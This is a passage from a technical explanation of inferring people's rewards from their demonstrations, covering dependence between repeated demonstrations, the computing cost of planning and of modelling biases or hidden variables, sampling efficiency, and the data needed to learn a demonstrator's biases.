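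This approach could handle dependence without an explicit model of it. If each training example contained several demonstrations by one person, the network could learn that the fifth repetition of a route adds little. A network trained on demonstrations by five different people would give a single commuter's repeated trips too much weight. Schwarzer and colleagues also train the network to minimize squared error, so it learns the posterior mean but not the spread. A robot that must decide when to ask a question would need a version that predicts the whole distribution.

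### Computing cost and data

Most of the computing time goes into planning, because the observer must compute the Q-values for every candidate reward. Rawat and Rust note that one sweep of the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is about 4 million steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 135 sweeps, so planning for 10,000 sampled rewards takes about 5 trillion steps.

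Adding a rationality parameter for each person barely increases this total, because the optimal Q-values don't depend on alpha. The observer can compute them once per reward and reuse them for everyone. Biases that affect planning require more computation. If a discount constant has five possible values, the observer must solve five planning problems per reward, though it can still reuse the solutions across people. If each of 20 people has their own beliefs about the roads, the observer must solve 20 planning problems per reward.

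Modelling the dependence takes the most computation when the hidden variable changes over time and the person takes it into account, as Zurcher did with the condition of his engines. The variable then becomes part of the state, so adding tiredness with ten levels would multiply the number of states by ten and the time per sweep by a hundred. The observer must also average over the variable's possible paths, as Norets did with Zurcher's hidden costs.

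Sampling also gets harder as demonstrations get longer. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found that simple draws from the prior became very inefficient because hardly any fitted the data. Their model based on near-optimal policies worked better because it samples policies that already fit the data. They also proved a bound on its sampling error when the list of rewards is finite. With 10,000 sampled policies and a discount factor of 0.95, the expected error in the value function is at most 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 20. The bound does not cover errors caused by a wrong prior.

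Methods that learn biases replace much of this calculation with data, but 7,000 tasks with known rewards, though easy to simulate, are hard to collect from people. A simpler model with one or two parameters per person needs far fewer tasks. Tasks with known rewards are especially useful when there is only one demonstrator, because the observer can see each error and check whether it recurs. For example, the observer could ask the commuter to reach a series of unfamiliar addresses as quickly as possible, and record how often he turns left when right is faster. The result will apply to his usual journey only if he makes the same kinds of mistake when following instructions as when pursuing his own aims.
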